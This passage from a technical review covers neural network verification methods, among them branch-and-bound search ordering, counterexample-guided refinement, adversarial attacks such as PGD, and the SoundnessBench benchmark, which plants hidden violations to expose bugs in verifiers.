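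The description does fit some older tools. According to Bunel and colleagues, the verifiers ReluVal and Neurify simply went through all their sub-problems, and Reluplex and Planet had no apparent priority either. Looking for violations first also has a precedent outside this kind of tree. *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, by Guo, Wan and colleagues, treats each wrong label as a separate sub-problem and, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, starts with the labels most similar to the correct one.

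The baseline in both papers is therefore weaker than the best earlier practice. On large networks, counterexample potentiality is almost the same as the lowest bound, so Bunel and colleagues' rule might have produced much of the reported gain. Neither paper includes a separate tool that uses this rule, but Oliva's tests of λ are close to a test of it. At λ = 0, the score ignores depth, and the greedy version takes the lowest bound first. At λ = 1, the score ignores the size of the bound, and the greedy version takes the deepest open sub-problem first, breaking ties at random.

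Zhang and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 1 on 25 problems for CIFAR-10 Wide. The average speedup over the baseline ranged from 3.39 to 4.69 and was highest at λ = 0.5. They conclude that both depth and the bound are useful guides. But even at λ = 1, where the size of the bound played no part, the greedy version was on average at least 3.39 times faster than the baseline, so most of the gain in this test did not depend on ranking sub-problems by their bounds. Going deep into the tree, instead of finishing every level first, may have been enough.

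The peak at λ = 0.5 is also hard to explain from the formula. This network has 6,244 ReLUs, so raising λ from 0 to 0.5 should change the order only where two bounds are almost equal. With 25 problems, a few lucky searches could account for the difference.

A test of the cooling rate also suggests that the ranking is not a very reliable guide to violations. On CIFAR-10 Wide, the annealing version of Oliva was faster on average than the greedy one when it multiplied the temperature by 0.999 in each round instead of 0.99. With the 0.999 factor, the temperature is still about 0.6 after 500 rounds, and Oliva goes against the ranking 36% of the time when the scores of two halves differ by 0.2. If the ranking were very reliable, going against it so often should have slowed the search.

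Solved counts and speedups do not show how often the lowest bound leads the verifier to the wrong region. Measuring this directly would mean checking whether each sub-problem the verifier chooses contains a real violation. That would require an exact solver for every sub-problem, so it would be feasible only on small networks.

### The comparison with α,β-CROWN

In both papers, every tool ran on a server with an eight-core processor, and neither paper lists a GPU. This makes little difference to the comparison with the baseline, which uses the same LP-based bounding method as ABONN and Oliva. But α,β-CROWN gets most of its speed from GPUs, so these results understate its performance.

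The size of the disadvantage is hard to estimate because the choice of problems clearly matters as well as the hardware. On this server, α,β-CROWN left between 62% and 68% of Oliva's problems unsettled on each of the three CIFAR-10 networks. Li and colleagues ran searches inside α,β-CROWN on a GPU, and with the standard BaBSR rule at most 5% of problems timed out for networks with the same three names. Their problems were different, though, and probably easier. In the later test by Ren and colleagues, α,β-CROWN also ran on an eight-core server but settled 83 of 100 problems on CIFAR-10 Base, compared with 58 of 173 in Oliva's test.

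The order can also matter less on a GPU, because α,β-CROWN can process thousands of sub-problems at once. If all the open sub-problems fit in one batch, the verifier bounds them all in the next step and doesn't need to rank them. A finished tree with 1,000 nodes never has more than about 500 sub-problems open at a time, so the order might make no difference on a problem of that size. On harder problems, with too many open sub-problems for one batch, a misleading ranking could still slow the search. Neither ABONN's nor Oliva's experiments test this case.

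### Other uses of the bound

Ren and colleagues use the bound to estimate how much work a proof still needs, instead of how likely a violation is. Along any path down the tree, the bound usually rises until it becomes positive and the verifier can close the sub-problem. BMiner tries to skip straight to that point. Suppose the original problem has a bound of −2 and a sub-problem ten splits down has a bound of −1.5. The bound has risen by 0.05 per split, so the stronger version of BMiner estimates that it will reach zero at depth 40. It splits 30 more neurons at once, computes the bound there, and corrects the estimate if it was wrong.

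This version took 17% to 29% less time than α,β-CROWN on average, depending on the network, but about 17% longer in the worst case. A very negative bound is useful to BMiner whether or not the region contains a violation, because a large gap means that more splits are needed. A loose relaxation therefore does not mislead BMiner in the way it misleads a search for violations.

Other work from the same group applies Oliva's ranking to incremental verification, where a network has changed slightly since the last proof. Developers often remove some of a network's weights or store them with less precision to make it run faster, and the new version then needs its own verification. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) introduced IVAN, a verifier that starts from the original network's search tree instead of a single unsplit problem. It also adjusts which neurons it splits based on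 how well the earlier splits worked.

IVAN uses the old tree to decide which sub-problems to examine, but not the order in which to examine them. In April 2025, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues published Olive, a tool that also chooses the order, in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*. Olive scores the sub-problems in the old tree by their depth and bound and starts with those most likely to contain a violation. In tests on 1,445 problems, using 15 altered versions of five networks, it was clearly faster than IVAN on problems with violations and about as fast on true properties, the same pattern as with Oliva.

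Reusing the old bounds can also make the ranking wrong. Even if a bound was tight for the original network, the change in weights may have moved the violation to a different part of the tree. Olive therefore has a balanced version that also explores sub-problems with low scores.

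## Can a spurious counterexample show the verifier where to refine?

After choosing a sub-problem, a verifier must choose which neuron to split, and a failed candidate can help. By running the network on the candidate, the verifier can calculate how much each relaxed neuron contributes to the difference between the relaxed margin and the real one. Most branch-and-bound tools discard this information after the test, but researchers who verify software have used this kind of information since 2000.

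### From programs to smaller networks

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues published counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) in 2000 as a method for model checking, which tests whether a program or circuit can reach a forbidden state. Most programs have too many states to check one by one, so the verifier groups them into a smaller abstract model that allows everything the program can do and some things it can't. If the model cannot reach a forbidden state, neither can the program. If the model can, the steps it takes to get there are a counterexample, and the verifier replays them on the real program. If the replay fails, the counterexample is spurious, and the verifier refines the model to rule it out and tries again.

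Suppose a program sets x to 0 and then keeps adding 2, and the property is that x never equals 7. An abstract model that records only whether x is zero or positive allows x = 7 after one step. The real program gives x = 2, so the counterexample is spurious. Refining the model to also record whether x is odd or even proves the property, because x is always even.

*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes the same loop for neural networks, with a second, usually smaller network as the abstract model. A counterexample is spurious if it violates the property in the abstract network but not in the original. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz built such a network by merging neurons in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2020). They describe an earlier attempt by Pulina and Tacchella (2010) that covered the sigmoid curve with rectangles.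 Its refinements were arbitrary, and it handled only a few dozen neurons.

The merging method is used to prove that a network's single output never exceeds some limit. The verifier first replaces each hidden neuron with up to four copies. Each copy's outgoing weights all have the same sign, and raising its value can only raise the output or can only lower it. The verifier can then merge copies within a layer that match in both respects. For neurons that raise the output, the merged neuron takes the largest of the incoming weights and the sum of the outgoing ones. The merged network's output is therefore at least as high as the original's on every input, so a limit proved for the merged network also holds for the original.

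Suppose the original network outputs 3 on some input and the merged network outputs 5. The difference doesn't matter if the output limit is 10. If the limit is 4, only the merged network exceeds it, so the input is a spurious counterexample and the verifier has to separate some of the merged neurons again.

To choose which neuron to separate, the verifier runs both networks on the counterexample. For each original neuron, it multiplies the change in an incoming weight by the change in the neuron's value, and takes the largest product. In one of the paper's examples, three neurons have the values 1, 4 and 2 at the counterexample, and the merged neuron that replaced them has the value 4. The products are 9, 0 and 4, so the verifier separates the first neuron. The products don't include the neuron's outgoing weight, so a large error may get priority even if it hardly affects the output.

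Elboher and colleagues tested the method on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, using the verifier Marabou to check each merged network. With a limit of 20 hours per problem, the method combined with Marabou solved 58 of 90 problems, and Marabou alone solved 35. On 900 robustness problems, the combination solved 805 and Marabou alone solved 893. On the 805 that both solved, the median time was 0.026 seconds for the combination and 15 seconds for Marabou alone. The combination may have solved fewer robustness problems because undoing the merges produces a network with up to four times as many neurons as the original.

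*CLEVEREST* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) sped up the loop by running an adversarial attack on the merged network before calling Marabou. Any input that violates the property on the merged network can guide the refinement, and an attack often finds one much faster than Marabou does. If the attack fails, the method calls Marabou. With a three-hour limit, it solved 62 of the same 90 problems, compared with 41 for the earlier tool. The average number of calls to Marabou fell from 2.24 to 1.00 per problem, and one call is the minimum because all 90 properties are true.

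These averages imply that the earlier loop typically encountered only one or two spurious counterexamples per problem, because it undid enough merges to exclude each one. Branch and bound changes much less after each failed test, since it splits a single neuron.

Zhao and colleagues also found that Marabou had wrongly reported a proof on 28 of the merged networks, all of which violated the property. Some of the developers confirmed the problem and traced it to networks that contain both very small and very large weights. Because the original properties are true, such a wrong proof still leads to the right final answer. Some of the 58 problems in the first experiment may have been solved this way.

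Researchers are still developing methods of this type. The method in *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) can delete a neuron instead of merging it, and uses the counterexample to estimate how much accuracy each possible repair would restore. *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement* merges neurons with similar output ranges. *Verification of FNN with Piecewise Linear Activation Functions Using CEGAR* (Link, 2025) leaves the network unchanged and refines the sets of values that its layers can produce.

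### Refining with the whole violating region

Yang and colleagues' tool, DeepSRGR, also keeps the full network, but it refines using all the points that violate the property in the relaxation, instead of one candidate. It adds the constraint "margin at most 0" to the relaxed constraints. Any real violation must satisfy all of these constraints, so the verifier can discard every input in the ball that cannot. It then solves linear programs to find the smallest and largest values that each input and each unstable neuron can take under the constraints, and repeats the bound propagation with these narrower intervals.

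In example A, the relaxed margin is 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5. Requiring it to be at most 0 gives

x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ −3,

which leaves a small triangle in the lower left of the square, with corners at (−1, −1), (0, −1) and (−1, −2/3). It covers about 4% of the square. Inside it, x₁ lies between −1 and 0, x₂ lies between −1 and −2/3, and the unstable neuron's input z = x₁ − x₂ lies between −1/3 and 1, instead of between −2 and 2. The new upper line is y₁ ≤ 0.75z + 0.25, and the margin becomes

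m ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 2.25.

The new bound's lowest value is 0.25, again at (−1, −1), where the first bound was −0.5. This bound applies only to the narrower box, but the first pass had already proved the margin positive everywhere outside it. The verifier has therefore proved the property without splitting a neuron.

The same step helps in example B, which contains a real violation. The constraint narrows z to the interval from −0.4 to 2, and the relaxed margin becomes approximately 1.67 − 0.23x₁ + 1.83x₂. Its lowest value is −0.4, at the real counterexample (1, −1). DeepSRGR would not report this counterexample, because it returns only "yes" or "unknown", but another verifier could run the network on that corner and stop.

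Yang and colleagues tested DeepSRGR on four networks with 50 MNIST images, using a difficult radius for each network. The table compares DeepSRGR with DeepPoly, which provides its initial bounds.

| Network (layers × neurons) | Proved by DeepPoly | Proved by DeepSRGR | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 14 | 35 | 13 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 6 × 100 | 19 | 31 | 28 minutes | 2.1 hours |
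| 6 × 200 | 14 | 25 | 1.7 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 9 × 200 | 25 | 36 | 2.5 hours | 17.2 hours |

DeepSRGR verified between 11 and 21 more images than DeepPoly on each network, all of them false alarms under DeepPoly. It spends most of its time solving linear programs. In a related test on the largest of these networks, DeepPoly left 987 neurons unstable for one image. DeepSRGR solves two linear programs for each unstable neuron and each of the 784 pixels, so the first round needs 3,542 linear programs for a single rival class.

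In this experiment, the tool also used a tighter constraint, "margin exactly 0". The margin is positive at the original image and changes continuously, so if it is negative anywhere in the ball, it must be zero somewhere in the ball. Showing that the margin is never zero there is therefore enough to rule out every violation.

DeepSRGR's refinement usually succeeds within a few rounds or not at all. By default, it stopped after five rounds, leaving 15 images unproved for the smallest network. It proved two of them when the limit was raised to 20 rounds, and no others when it was raised to 50. The method never splits the problem, so it cannot make progress once the intervals stop shrinking.

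Yang and colleagues used the whole region partly because they thought it was hard to construct a single concrete counterexample in their setting. The corner rule described earlier avoids this difficulty.

### How DRG-BaB chooses a neuron

DRG-BaB, which Li and colleagues published in 2026, brings CEGAR into branch and bound. DRG stands for "directional relaxation gap", the relaxation error of a neuron in the direction that lowers the margin. For each open sub-problem, the method computes the relaxed bound and tests the corner candidate in the usual way. If the candidate is spurious, the method chooses the neuron to split in three steps:

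1. Look up the coefficient A that bound propagation assigned to each unstable neuron's output.
2. Find the neuron's input z at the candidate. If A is negative, measure how far the upper line lies above the ReLU there. If A is positive, count the error as zero.
3. Multiply this error by |A| and split the neuron with the highest score.

In example A, the only unstable neuron has a coefficient of −1 and an input of 0 at the candidate. The upper line is 1 above the ReLU there, so the score is 1. The score equals the difference between the relaxed margin of −0.5 and the real margin of 0.5.

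The same accounting works with any number of neurons. Each line that bound propagation substitutes lowers the expression at a given input by |A| times the distance between the line and the ReLU. Ignoring the β terms for earlier splits, this gives

real margin at x − relaxed margin at x = sum of |A| × error over all unstable neurons,

provided the sum includes both upper-line and lower-line errors. The score is therefore the exact share of the failure that comes from a neuron's upper line.

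Removing one share may not be enough to exclude the candidate. If the relaxed margin is −0.5 and the highest score is 0.2, the same input would still violate the property in the relaxation after the split, unless the split also tightened the relaxation of other neurons. The minimum can also move to another input where the relaxation is just as loose. Once the verifier has made some splits, the scores may also describe a corner that lies outside the sub-problem.

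DRG-BaB ignores lower-line errors because α-CROWN can reduce them without splitting. The one-input network from earlier shows how, with the margin

ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) + 0.1.

With DeepPoly's slopes, the relaxed bound is −0.4. Giving both lower lines the same slope makes the x terms cancel and raises the bound to 0.1, the true minimum. The upper line cannot be adjusted this way because the ends of the neuron's interval fix it completely. Li and colleagues therefore reserve splits for upper-line errors. But no single slope removes the lower-line error on both sides of the kink, and adjusting the slopes is not always enough.

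### Rules that ignore the candidate

The standard alternatives never look at where the relaxation failed. BaBSR, the rule of Bunel and colleagues, estimates how much each split would raise the bound. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, explain the calculation. The formula for the bound is a sum with separate terms for each neuron, so the verifier can work out how those terms would change if the neuron became linear, without computing a new bound. One term covers the neuron's constant, or bias. The other is the amount that the upper line's intercept costs,

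|A| × u|l|/(u + |l|).

This equals DRG-BaB's score at z = 0, where the error is largest. BaBSR in effect assumes the worst case for every neuron, although there may be no input that puts them all at z = 0.

FSB (filtered smart branching) instead tries out some of the possible splits, measures the resulting bounds and picks the split with the best result. This provides better information than a formula, but each decision takes more time and memory.

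Li and colleagues use two neurons to show why the candidate is useful. Neuron A's input ranges from −2 to 18, and neuron B's from −4 to 4. Their weights in the margin are equal, and must be negative for the upper lines to matter. At the candidate, A's input is 8 and B's is 0. A's upper line, 0.9z + 1.8, gives 9 where the ReLU gives 8, an error of 1. B's upper line, 0.5z + 2, gives 2 where the ReLU gives 0, an error of 2. DRG-BaB therefore splits B, while a rule based on the width of the input range would split A.

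BaBSR would probably split B too, without using a candidate, because its intercept term is 2 for B and 1.8 for A, though the bias terms could reverse this choice. The candidate matters if B's interval is narrower, for example from −3 to 3. B's intercept term is then 1.5, which is smaller than A's, but B's error at the candidate is 1.5, still larger than A's error of 1.

### Results on both sides

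Li and colleagues ran all three rules inside α,β-CROWN, apparently on 100 problems for each CIFAR-10 network. The table gives the mean number of branches, with the median in brackets, and the mean time.

| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (1), 9.8 s | 8 (0), 7.1 s | 6 (0), 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (5), 25.2 s | 52,884 (4), 30.9 s | 19,768 (3), 19.6 s |
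| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (52), 40.7 s | 48,757 (50), 29.4 s | 34,936 (32), 26.1 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (0), 8.5 s | 996 (0), 9.6 s | 651 (0), 8.4 s |

On average, DRG-BaB needed fewer branches than BaBSR on two networks and more on the other two. On CIFAR-10 Deep, the average dropped from 1,699 with BaBSR to 8 with DRG-BaB, but this drop could come from very few problems. BaBSR's median there is 1, and a single search with 170,000 branches among 100 problems would account for the difference. The average time fell by less than three seconds.

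The result on CIFAR-10 Wide is also sensitive to a few searches. DRG-BaB used no more branches than BaBSR on 83% of the problems, but its mean branch count was 58% higher. It timed out on 4% of the problems and BaBSR on 3%. Over 100 problems, one extra search that reaches a million branches raises the mean by 10,000, about half of the gap.

FSB had the lowest mean number of branches on all four networks and the lowest mean time on three. DRG-BaB had the lowest median time on each CIFAR-10 network. DRG-BaB therefore seems to be a good choice for typical problems, where looking ahead takes more time than it saves, while FSB does better on the hard problems that dominate the means.

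### How much of the gain comes from the candidate?

Li and colleagues tested the parts of the score separately by changing one at a time. The first variant measures each neuron's error at the centre of the input box instead of at the candidate. The second uses the intercept, which doesn't depend on any input. The third keeps the candidate but replaces the relaxation's coefficients with the real network's gradient. They also included BaBSR for comparison.

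| Rule | Mean branches, CIFAR-10 Deep | Mean branches, CIFAR-10 Wide |
|---|---|---|
| DRG-BaB | 8 | 52,884 |
| Error at the box centre | 11 | 79,847 |
| Intercept | 11,385 | 96,097 |
| Real gradient at the candidate | 310,939 | 695,209 |
| BaBSR | 1,699 | 33,533 |

On CIFAR-10 Deep, almost none of the gain over BaBSR depends on the candidate. Measuring errors at the centre of the box instead still reduces the mean number of branches from 1,699 to 11. The centre is the original image, which stays the same in every sub-problem because the verifier splits neurons and not the box, so it gives no information about where the bound failed. These problems may be too easy to show a difference, though, since no rule can improve much on 11 branches.

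The evidence for the candidate is better on CIFAR-10 Wide, where using it instead of the centre reduced the mean number of branches by about a third. But BaBSR needed fewer branches than either variant, so the candidate improved this score without making it the best rule. The paper gives no timeout rates for the variants, and a few long searches could have produced much of the difference here too.

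The intercept variant's medians, 0 on Deep and 3 on Wide, were as good as or better than DRG-BaB's 0 and 4. Its poor means come from a minority of problems, possibly because the intercept can give a high score to several neurons that are never near the kink at the same time, while the errors at an actual input, whether the candidate or the centre, are consistent with one another.

A candidate is of little use without the right coefficients, as the gradient variant shows. The gradient with respect to a neuron's input is zero when the neuron is inactive, even if its upper line causes a large error. In example A, the neuron's input at the candidate is exactly 0, where most software also sets the gradient to zero. The variant would therefore give the only neuron responsible for the failure a score of zero.

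On Deep, ignoring the lower-line errors mattered more than the choice of input. When Li and colleagues counted both kinds of error, the verifier averaged 976 branches there, compared with 9 when they counted only the upper-line errors. On CIFAR-10 Base, the averages were 43,855 and 578. These figures cover only problems that both versions solved, which is why 578 is so far below the 48,757 in the earlier table. Counting both kinds of error accounts exactly for the failure at the candidate but led to more branches, so the best neuron to split is often not the one that contributes most to that failure.

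The paper's summary of this comparison mistakenly counts only the Wide and Deep networks and leaves out Base. It reports that the upper-line version needed fewer branches on 63 problems, tied on 133 and never needed more. Across all three networks, it needed fewer on 124 problems, tied on 167 and needed more on one. The paper's overall branch averages and total times also leave out Base. The correction does not change the conclusion, because the upper-line version still needs fewer branches on nearly every problem where the two versions differ.

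The current results support measuring the relaxation error at an actual input, but give only limited support for the claim that the spurious counterexample is the best input to use. A more direct test would compare the spurious counterexample with a random input from the box and with the exact minimiser from an LP, on the same hard problems.

### When the counterexample is a pair of inputs

Some properties compare two runs of a network, so a counterexample consists of two inputs. One such property is global robustness, which requires that for any two inputs in a region that differ by at most ε in each coordinate, a chosen output differs by at most δ. Both inputs can vary, whereas local robustness fixes one in advance. SABRE, a tool from Fukuda and colleagues' 2026 paper, uses branch and bound to verify global robustness.

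SABRE relaxes both runs of the network and the difference between them at each neuron, which the paper calls a relational neuron. If the relaxed output difference can exceed δ, an LP solver returns a pair of inputs, and SABRE runs the network on both. If the actual outputs differ by more than δ, the property is false. Otherwise, the pair is spurious, and SABRE discards it and chooses the next split with an estimate modelled on BaBSR.

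The verifier splits on the sign of a difference, for example whether a neuron's input is higher in the first run than in the second. Unlike an ordinary ReLU split, this doesn't make the neuron linear. If its inputs in the two runs are 3 and 1, its outputs differ by 2. If its inputs are −1 and −3, the inputs still differ by 2, but both outputs are 0. A positive input difference guarantees only that the output difference lies between zero and the input difference.

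As a result, false alarms can persist after SABRE has split every relational neuron. Take the network

N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which always equals x, with x between −1 and 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.15. The property holds because the outputs never differ by more than 0.1. But after both relational splits, the relaxation still allows each neuron to contribute a difference of 0.1, for a total of 0.2. The inputs 0.05 and −0.05 are one such spurious pair, and SABRE has nothing left to split. Splitting on the signs of the neurons' inputs in each run separately would make the network linear and prove the property.

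Fukuda and colleagues chose relational splits because they usually tighten the bound on the difference faster. They tested SABRE on 817 problems, starting each one with RaVeN, a relaxed verifier that doesn't split. The table shows how many problems RaVeN solved and how many more each splitting method solved. The range for individual splits covers two versions that choose the neuron differently.

| Benchmark | Problems | RaVeN | SABRE | Individual splits | Random relational splits |
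|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 230 | 42 | +67 | +9 to 12 | +44 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 31 | +54 | +23 to 27 | +44 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | +27 | +6 to 8 | +11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | +23 | +28 to 31 | +8 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | +33 | +23 to 24 | +9 |

SABRE added 204 problems in total, about twice as many as either version with individual splits. Even random relational splits added 116. On CIFAR-10, however, individual splits did better overall. They added 16 problems to SABRE's 5 when inputs differed by at most 1/256, but only 4 to SABRE's 8 at 3/256. Relational splits seem to help most when the difference between the runs can be large.

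SABRE and RaVeN together left 498 problems unsettled, and the results do not show how many of these were false alarms. On these problems, SABRE probably ran out of time more often than it ran out of neurons to split, since Fukuda and colleagues report that difficult problems often have more relational neurons than it can split within the time limit. They leave combining relational and individual splits to future work. A version that eventually split every individual neuron in both runs, and solved the remaining linear problems exactly, would be complete.

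## Can adversarial attacks find the real counterexamples that relaxation misses?

An adversarial attack ignores the relaxation and searches for a violation on the real network. Most verifiers use projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues made standard in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018). PGD starts at a random input in the ball and computes the gradient of the margin, which shows how the margin responds to a small change in each coordinate. It moves every coordinate by a small step η in the direction that lowers the margin, then returns any coordinate that has left the ball to its nearest permitted value:

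x ← clip(x − η · sign(∇m(x))).

The attack repeats this until the margin reaches zero or the steps run out, and usually tries several random starts. Any violation it finds is real, apart from rounding error. If it finds none, the property may still be false. A relaxed verifier that succeeds proves the property for the whole ball, but any candidate counterexample it returns may be spurious.

Example B shows how PGD can fail. If the attack starts where x₁ > x₂, the neuron is active and the margin is 2 − 0.4x₁ + 2x₂. Each step raises x₁ and lowers x₂, which leads to the real counterexample at (1, −1). If it starts where x₁ < x₂, the neuron is inactive and the margin is 2 + 0.6x₁ + x₂, so each step lowers both coordinates until the attack reaches (−1, −1), the same corner as the spurious candidate. Most software sets the neuron's gradient to zero at this point, so PGD stays there, where the margin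 is 0.4.

Half of random starts therefore succeed, and a run of ten starts fails completely about once in a thousand times. Without the gradient, a randomly chosen input is a violation only 2.5% of the time.

### Why most tools attack first

If an attack succeeds, the verifier doesn't need to build a search tree, and a failed attack usually takes little time. In the later safeNLP runtimes that Ladner and colleagues list, SuperSimple usually found a violation in 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. It took about 3.5 seconds to complete a proof, including the failed attack. NNV also looks for violations first, by testing a fixed number of sample inputs. Agate runs its attack and bounding in parallel.

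A simple attack finds most of the violations that stronger tools find. SuperSimple finds counterexamples only with PGD, and it received credit for 1,007 violations in the 2026 main track, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN. Of the 175-violation difference, 95 are on six benchmarks where SuperSimple settled no instances, and 45 are on SoundnessBench, whose designers hid violations from attacks. On the remaining benchmarks, SuperSimple found 97% as many violations as α,β-CROWN (1,007 versus 1,042). Without safeNLP, which supplies nearly two-thirds of these violations, the figure is 91%.

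These percentages probably overstate PGD's success because they count only violations that α,β-CROWN found. On CIFAR-100, for example, α,β-CROWN left 40 of 200 instances unresolved, and some of them may contain violations that are hard for any tool to find.

PGD also needs a useful gradient. The traffic-sign benchmark has networks that use the sign function, which is flat except for a jump at zero. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so plain PGD has no direction to follow. Only three tools found violations on this benchmark: α,β-CROWN found 36, vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one.

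SobolBox works from sampled inputs, so it needs no gradient. It found 42 of the 47 known violations on ACAS Xu, whose networks have five inputs, but only 203 of 662 on safeNLP, whose networks have 30. Two likely reasons are safeNLP's larger input space and its shorter time limit, which is 20 seconds compared with almost two minutes on ACAS Xu.

### Starting from a spurious candidate

A verifier can also start an attack from a spurious candidate, using the real network's gradient to search nearby for a real counterexample. Henriksen and Lomuscio built this kind of local search into their verifier VeriNet, described in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (2020).

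In example B, PGD cannot leave the candidate (−1, −1), but starting at (−0.99, −1) instead activates the neuron. PGD then increases x₁ along the bottom edge, and the margin becomes negative once x₁ passes 0.

Local search helps even more in the one-input network with margin |x − 0.5| − 0.3, where the corner rule never finds a violation. PGD finds one from either end of the interval, moving left from x = 1 to reach the violations at 0.8, or right from x = −1 to reach them at 0.2.

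Starting an attack from the relaxation's candidate counterexample is less useful when the relaxation is very loose, because the candidate may be no closer to a violation than a random input.

Two papers on training verifiable networks used the same branch-and-bound framework, OVAL, but searched for violations differently. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) ran a gradient attack repeatedly on each property, with a variety of settings. The attack, MI-FGSM, uses momentum, so earlier gradient steps influence the direction of later ones. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) evaluated the network only at the points where the relaxation reached its lowest bound. This takes almost no extra computation, but it misses violations that lie a few gradient steps away from a spurious candidate. The two papers verified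 different networks, so their results can't be used to measure how many violations the second method missed.

### Attacking one rival class at a time

A verifier that checks the rival classes in a fixed order may prove several margins positive before it reaches the one that fails. Guo, Wan and colleagues' eager falsification instead starts with the rivals most likely to produce a violation.

*Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (2020) showed that the verification problem reduces to one problem per wrong label, and added this approach to three existing verifiers. As with sub-problems, checking the labels in a good order saves time only when the property is false. The verifier could order the labels by their relaxed bounds, but a loose relaxation could produce a bad order here too.

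### Attacks that search over neuron signs

PGD gets stuck in example B because it must change the neuron's sign to make progress, and the gradient on the inactive side does not lead there. Some attacks therefore search over the neurons' signs, since fixing all the signs makes the network linear. In *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, Croce and Hein (2018) optimised directly over these linear regions. They argued that this makes the attack harder to block with defences that only mask the gradient.

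Huan Zhang and colleagues combined the idea with a verifier's search tree in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (2022). Their attack uses relaxed bounds to choose which combinations of signs to explore, and fast attacks to find starting points. Unlike a verifier, it can discard a branch without proving it safe. This makes the search faster, but a failed search still doesn't prove that no counterexample exists.

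Oliva and ABONN are more recent related methods that order sub-problems to find violations sooner. The 2026 competition entry ACT draws on both and on eager falsification, but it did not find more violations than plain PGD. On the nine benchmarks where both ACT and SuperSimple found violations, ACT found 752 and SuperSimple 960. ACT did better on ACAS Xu (46 to 38) and SAT ReLU (50 to 34). Much of its shortfall comes from safeNLP and from an image benchmark, also named CORA, where ACT found four violations and SuperSimple 126. A difference that large could come from an implementation problem, so the totals are weak evidence about the methods.

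### How SoundnessBench hides a violation

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) addressed the problem of unchecked proofs, described earlier, by training networks to contain violations they had chosen in advance. A tool that reports a proof of a property with a known violation must have a bug.

The violations also have to be hard for attacks to find. Otherwise, a tool's initial PGD attack would find them and the tool would stop before computing any bounds, so a bug in the bounding code would go unnoticed.

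For each planted violation, the researchers choose a random original input and a second input near a corner of the surrounding box, where every coordinate has moved by at least 98% of the radius. Training then combines two goals:

- At the planted input, the wrong class should lead the correct one by at least 0.01. The training stops pushing at that point, because a larger lead makes the violation easier for attacks to find.
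- Everywhere else, the network should resist PGD. The training uses up to 300 of the most recent attack results for each example, since correcting only the latest one tends to undo the earlier corrections.

Both details help keep violations hidden. In tests on small convolutional networks, no violations stayed hidden when the training used only the latest attack result. Without the limit on the lead, an average of at most 1.2 out of 10 stayed hidden, compared with 5.8 to 10 with it.

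Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks with ten planted violations each. They attacked all 260 instances with PGD, using 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, a collection of several attacks. They kept the 206 instances on which these attacks found no counterexample. They added 260 instances with no planted violation so that a developer cannot assume every property is false.

The hidden violations lie very close to inputs that the network classifies correctly. On one network with a radius of 0.5, the average distance was 0.00026, about 1/2000 of the radius. The training target for the margin, 0.01, is still far larger than ordinary rounding error.

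### What the benchmark revealed about verifiers

Zhou and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou, with 100 seconds per instance. Three of the tools reported false proofs.

| Tool | Type of network | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | Average pooling | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | Average pooling | 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | Tanh | 10 |
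| Marabou, 2023 version | Vision transformer | 19 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same bug because both compute bounds with the library auto_LiRPA. An average-pooling layer replaces each small window of values with its average. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, and silently computed wrong bounds when it moved by less or more. Comparing the two tools with each other might never have exposed the error, since they agreed on all ten instances. The library's developers fixed it after receiving the test cases. Marabou's developers suspected the connection to the solver Gurobi, but the exact cause remains unknown.

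These bugs have the opposite effect to relaxation, because they made the bound too high and hid real counterexamples.

No tool reported a false proof on the fully connected networks or the plain convolutional ones. Their code for those networks may still have bugs, because the benchmark may miss small errors. To test the benchmark's sensitivity, Zhou and colleagues shrank the input and neuron intervals in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which makes their proofs invalid. The first false proof appeared only after they shrank the intervals by 26% to 50%, depending on the network. When they made the tools skip random sub-problems instead, they had to skip at least 38% of them before a false proof appeared.

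The tools rarely found the hidden violations. On the plain convolutional networks, no tool found more than 4% of them on average for any architecture. Some other networks were exceptions. On one average-pooling network, α,β-CROWN's success rate ranged from 56% to 67% over five random seeds, a variation that Zhou and colleagues attribute to the random starts of its PGD attack. Another attack can therefore still find a violation that one very long attack missed.

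### The 2026 competition version

The α,β-CROWN team proposed a new version of SoundnessBench for the 2026 competition, with 60 instances on two networks and an average time limit of 150 seconds.

| Tool | Violations found | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 45 | 14 |
| vibecheck | 39 | 14 |
| n2v | 14 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 | 14 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 14 |
| CORA | 0 | 14 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 |

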